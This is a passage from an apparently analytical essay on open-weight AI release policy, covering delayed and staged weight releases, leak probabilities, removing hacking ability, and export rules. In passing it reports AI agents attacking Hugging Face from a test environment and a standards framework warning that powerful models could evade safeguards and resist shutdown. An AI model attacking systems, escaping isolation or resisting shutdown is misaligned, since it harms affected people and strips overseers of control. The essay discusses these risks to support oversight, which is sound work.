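Two weeks is too short for defenders to patch most of a large backlog of flaws. If open-source maintainers took about eight weeks to patch the 97 flaws they had fixed by late May, at that rate they would have patched roughly two dozen more in another two weeks, out of a backlog of about 1,500. Maintainers can work faster on the most serious flaws, and a large company may need only days to repair its own service.

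A delay of h months simply adds to the lag L. If defenders need a months, people are then exposed for

a − L − h

months, if the result is positive. In the earlier example, where a was ten months and L was six, Z.ai's two weeks would reduce the exposure from four months to three and a half. Removing it would take a delay of four months.

Z.ai could not have guaranteed a four-month delay by itself. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in r months, the effective delay is the smaller of h and r. Leading open-weight models came out about five weeks apart that summer: GLM-5.2 in mid-June, Kimi K3's weights in late July and GLM-5.3's at the end of August. These models were not equally capable, so r might have been longer than five weeks for GLM-5.3, but Z.ai could not have known how much longer.

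In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text by the standards of the time. It held back the largest version until November for fear of misuse. In August, two young researchers published their own replication of the largest version, which they had built from the published method with enough computing power and no leaked weights. People who wanted to misuse the model could therefore get an equivalent three months before OpenAI released its own.

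A delay is more useful for finding a model's own faults, because only that model has them and the developer still controls it. The developer can offer the model as a service, watch how its agents behave, and switch it off if something goes wrong. How much the developer learns depends on how many agents run and for how long. If no incidents are observed in n days of agent operation, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per day of operation.

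If 10,000 hosted agents run for two weeks (140,000 agent-days) without a rogue incident, the rate is probably below one incident in 47,000 agent-days. If 100,000 unsupervised copies ran after release, a rate at that limit would still mean about two incidents a day. Six months of hosted operation without an incident would lower that to about one every six days.

Even this is optimistic, because hosted agents run behind filters and under their developer's supervision. The developer could make the trial more realistic by running some agents in isolation, without filters and with the alterations that users commonly make. The isolation would have to be very good, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment of that kind.

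Delaying the release of weights also keeps a developer able to halt every copy of a model for longer. If a rogue incident happens in the tenth week, a developer with a three-month delay can still stop them all, while one with a two-week delay can stop only the copies it runs itself. The longer delay helps whatever competitors publish in the meantime, because their models have different faults.

### Releasing in stages

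DeepSeek's policy requires it to consider a staged release for L2 models. Its accounts of the policy do not set out the stages, but a developer could begin with a hosted service, then give the weights to selected defenders, publish a smaller version, and publish the full model last. At each stage, it could look for problems and stop if it found any.

In the first stage, every copy can still be switched off. In the stage for selected defenders, this is true only if all of them protect the file and delete it when asked. In return, those defenders would get a model they can run on their own machines.

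Leaks are the main weakness. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. If each of n recipients has an independent chance ℓ of leaking the weights during the trial, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40 percent. With ten recipients, it is just under 10 percent. A developer who wants to keep being able to recall a model should therefore start with few recipients, or let them run it on machines the developer can switch off.

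A smaller version of a model, released first, can serve as a trial and should do less damage if something goes wrong. But no one can withdraw it, and it is more likely than the large model to run on a home computer.

### Removing a dangerous ability

Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights, 观察者网 reports. DeepSeek's policy also lists removing dangerous abilities as an option when the company finds a risk unacceptable.

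How long such a reduction lasts depends on the method. Fine-tuning easily undoes trained refusals. A developer can instead leave material about attacks out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less ability to recover. DeepSeek prefers safeguards that survive publication, which should lead it to favor filtering, and 程 reports that the company already filters its training data. Hacking ability is hard to remove this way, though, because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model that can find and repair a flaw can usually help someone exploit it.

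Removing an ability from a model does not preserve the option to halt it, and Alibaba's published weights would be no easier to recall. But it does reduce the chance that anyone will need to recall them, which can be just as valuable if the removal works.

This approach also depends less on what competitors do. An attacker who finds Tencent's model too weak will pick another, so the approach no longer reduces deliberate misuse once any developer publishes a strong hacking model. But a shopkeeper doesn't choose an agent for its hacking skill. If the agent goes wrong and its model has little such skill, it is less likely to break into anything, whatever other models are available.

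Limiting what open-weight models understand about cyberattacks also hinders defenders. GLM-5.2 would have been much less help to Hugging Face's responders in July if it had not understood attack code.

Alibaba can also keep some weights private. In 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a hosted service, while it published smaller models. A company may do this to earn more money from its best model, rather than for safety. It can switch the model off in a halt in either case, but a commercial policy is less dependable than a safety policy because it can change as soon as publishing the weights becomes more profitable.

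### Rules that bind several developers

A government could require what DeepSeek has offered voluntarily. According to the Actualno article, Chinese rules have mostly covered online services for the domestic public and largely left alone open-weight releases on international sites. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee warned in the third edition of its AI safety framework that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The article presents DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of this change in attitude. A binding rule on releases would also have to deal with copies that no shutdown order can reach, in addition to the resistance to shutdown described in the framework.

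Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a Chinese rule could bind many developers at once. DeepSeek would then have less reason to fear losing users to Moonshot if it held back its weights.

China could do this through export controls that forbid companies to send the weights of strong models abroad, including by uploading them to a site that foreigners can use. Such a rule would keep the weights away from foreign users, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve the ability to halt the models. If companies could still share the weights freely inside China, thousands of people might hold copies, and the government would have no practical way to switch them all off. One of those people could also post the weights abroad. To preserve the ability to halt the models, the rule would have to limit copying within China as well.

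American export law has treated publication as a reason not to restrict a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted all published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is secrecy, because published weights are no longer secret. It makes little sense if the purpose is to ensure that models can be switched off, because the rule covered only models that someone can still switch off.

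An export rule would need to apply before publication, and treat the first upload as the decisive act, to preserve the ability to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would allow this only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, so it would not impose a waiting period on a model that had shown no sign of danger.

National rules don't stop developers in other countries from publishing. If China restricted its companies and the United States did not, an American company could release the next strong open-weight model and win the users its Chinese competitors had lost. Under DeepSeek's policy, that release would raise O and could return several Chinese models to L1. If a binding rule used the same moving comparison, a single foreign release could automatically loosen the restrictions on every developer the rule covered.

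A fixed limit would avoid this but would put domestic companies under growing pressure as foreign models improved. One compromise is to let the limit move for misuse risks but keep it fixed for loss-of-control risks, because a competitor's release does not fix a model's own faults.
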